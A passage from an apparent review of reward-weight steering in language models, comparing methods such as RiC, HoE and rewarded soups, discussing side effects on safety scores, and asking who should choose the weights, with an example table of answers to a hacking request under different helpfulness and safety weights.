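| HoE | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +1.8 |

RiC gained the most verbosity but lost 8.3 points of correctness, from 70.7 to 62.4. Nearly halving the weight on correctness should cause some loss. But the other methods lost less than 1 point under the same change, so most of RiC's loss probably comes from the method rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

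HoE's complexity score hardly moved, which makes its small side effects less impressive. It started with higher scores than rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding on every attribute, and it still had the best weighted total after the weights changed. Rewarded soups gave the user more control over complexity with about the same drop in correctness. A cleaner test would change one weight at a time, and human ratings would show whether readers notice changes of 2 or 3 points.

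Side effects are more serious when safety is among the objectives. Son and colleagues used five UltraFeedback objectives, including safety, and scored them with ArmoRM's heads. Safety fell when they steered only towards instruction following, and also when they gave all five objectives equal weight.

The effect of a weight also depends on where it starts. Kong and colleagues publish three answers to a request for help with hacking a computer network, with scores from 0 to 1:

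| Weights on helpfulness and safety | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Advice on how to attack | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Refusal that suggests legitimate resources | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0 and 1 | Bare refusal | 0.30 | 0.79 |

Moving from the first setting to the second raises safety by 0.56 and lowers helpfulness by 0.26. Moving the weights by the same amount again raises safety by only 0.05 and lowers helpfulness by 0.35.

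### Who chooses the weights

Developers or their programs chose the weights in most of the systems covered so far. NVIDIA searched for the weights that scored best on RewardBench, and ArmoRM learns its weights from preference pairs. Studies of steering usually simulate users with lists of preset weights, and reward models score most of the results. These experiments show that changing the weights can change the scores, but they don't test whether people can find the weights that give them the answers they want.

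Some evidence suggests that developers find it hard to steer a model by changing reward weights. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, hoping that the policy would put correctness first. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of long answers. Developers may therefore need to change how the rewards interact before the weights become a useful control.

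Son and colleagues point out that the right weights are often unknown. A developer can search for weights that work well on test prompts, but those weights may not suit what users ask later. Demographic information doesn't reliably predict what an individual wants. Decomposed Reward Models learn weights from a person's past choices, but only when those choices are available.

RMOD avoids the problem by always trying to improve the objective with the lowest score. This is also a value judgement, because it treats every objective as equally important, and it assumes that the scores are comparable. If one reward model rarely gives scores above 0.3, its objective will get most of the weight even when the response is fine.

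Users may find it easier to choose between sample answers than between numerical weights. The three replies to the hacking request show what each setting does, whereas a safety weight of 0.5 means little on its own. A developer could generate such samples for a few settings and let users pick one.

Users shouldn't control every attribute, though. Kong and colleagues warn that anyone with access to their experts and gating networks could easily switch to a less safe setting. A developer could let users adjust verbosity and complexity while handling safety outside the weighted sum, for example with a threshold like Llama 2's.
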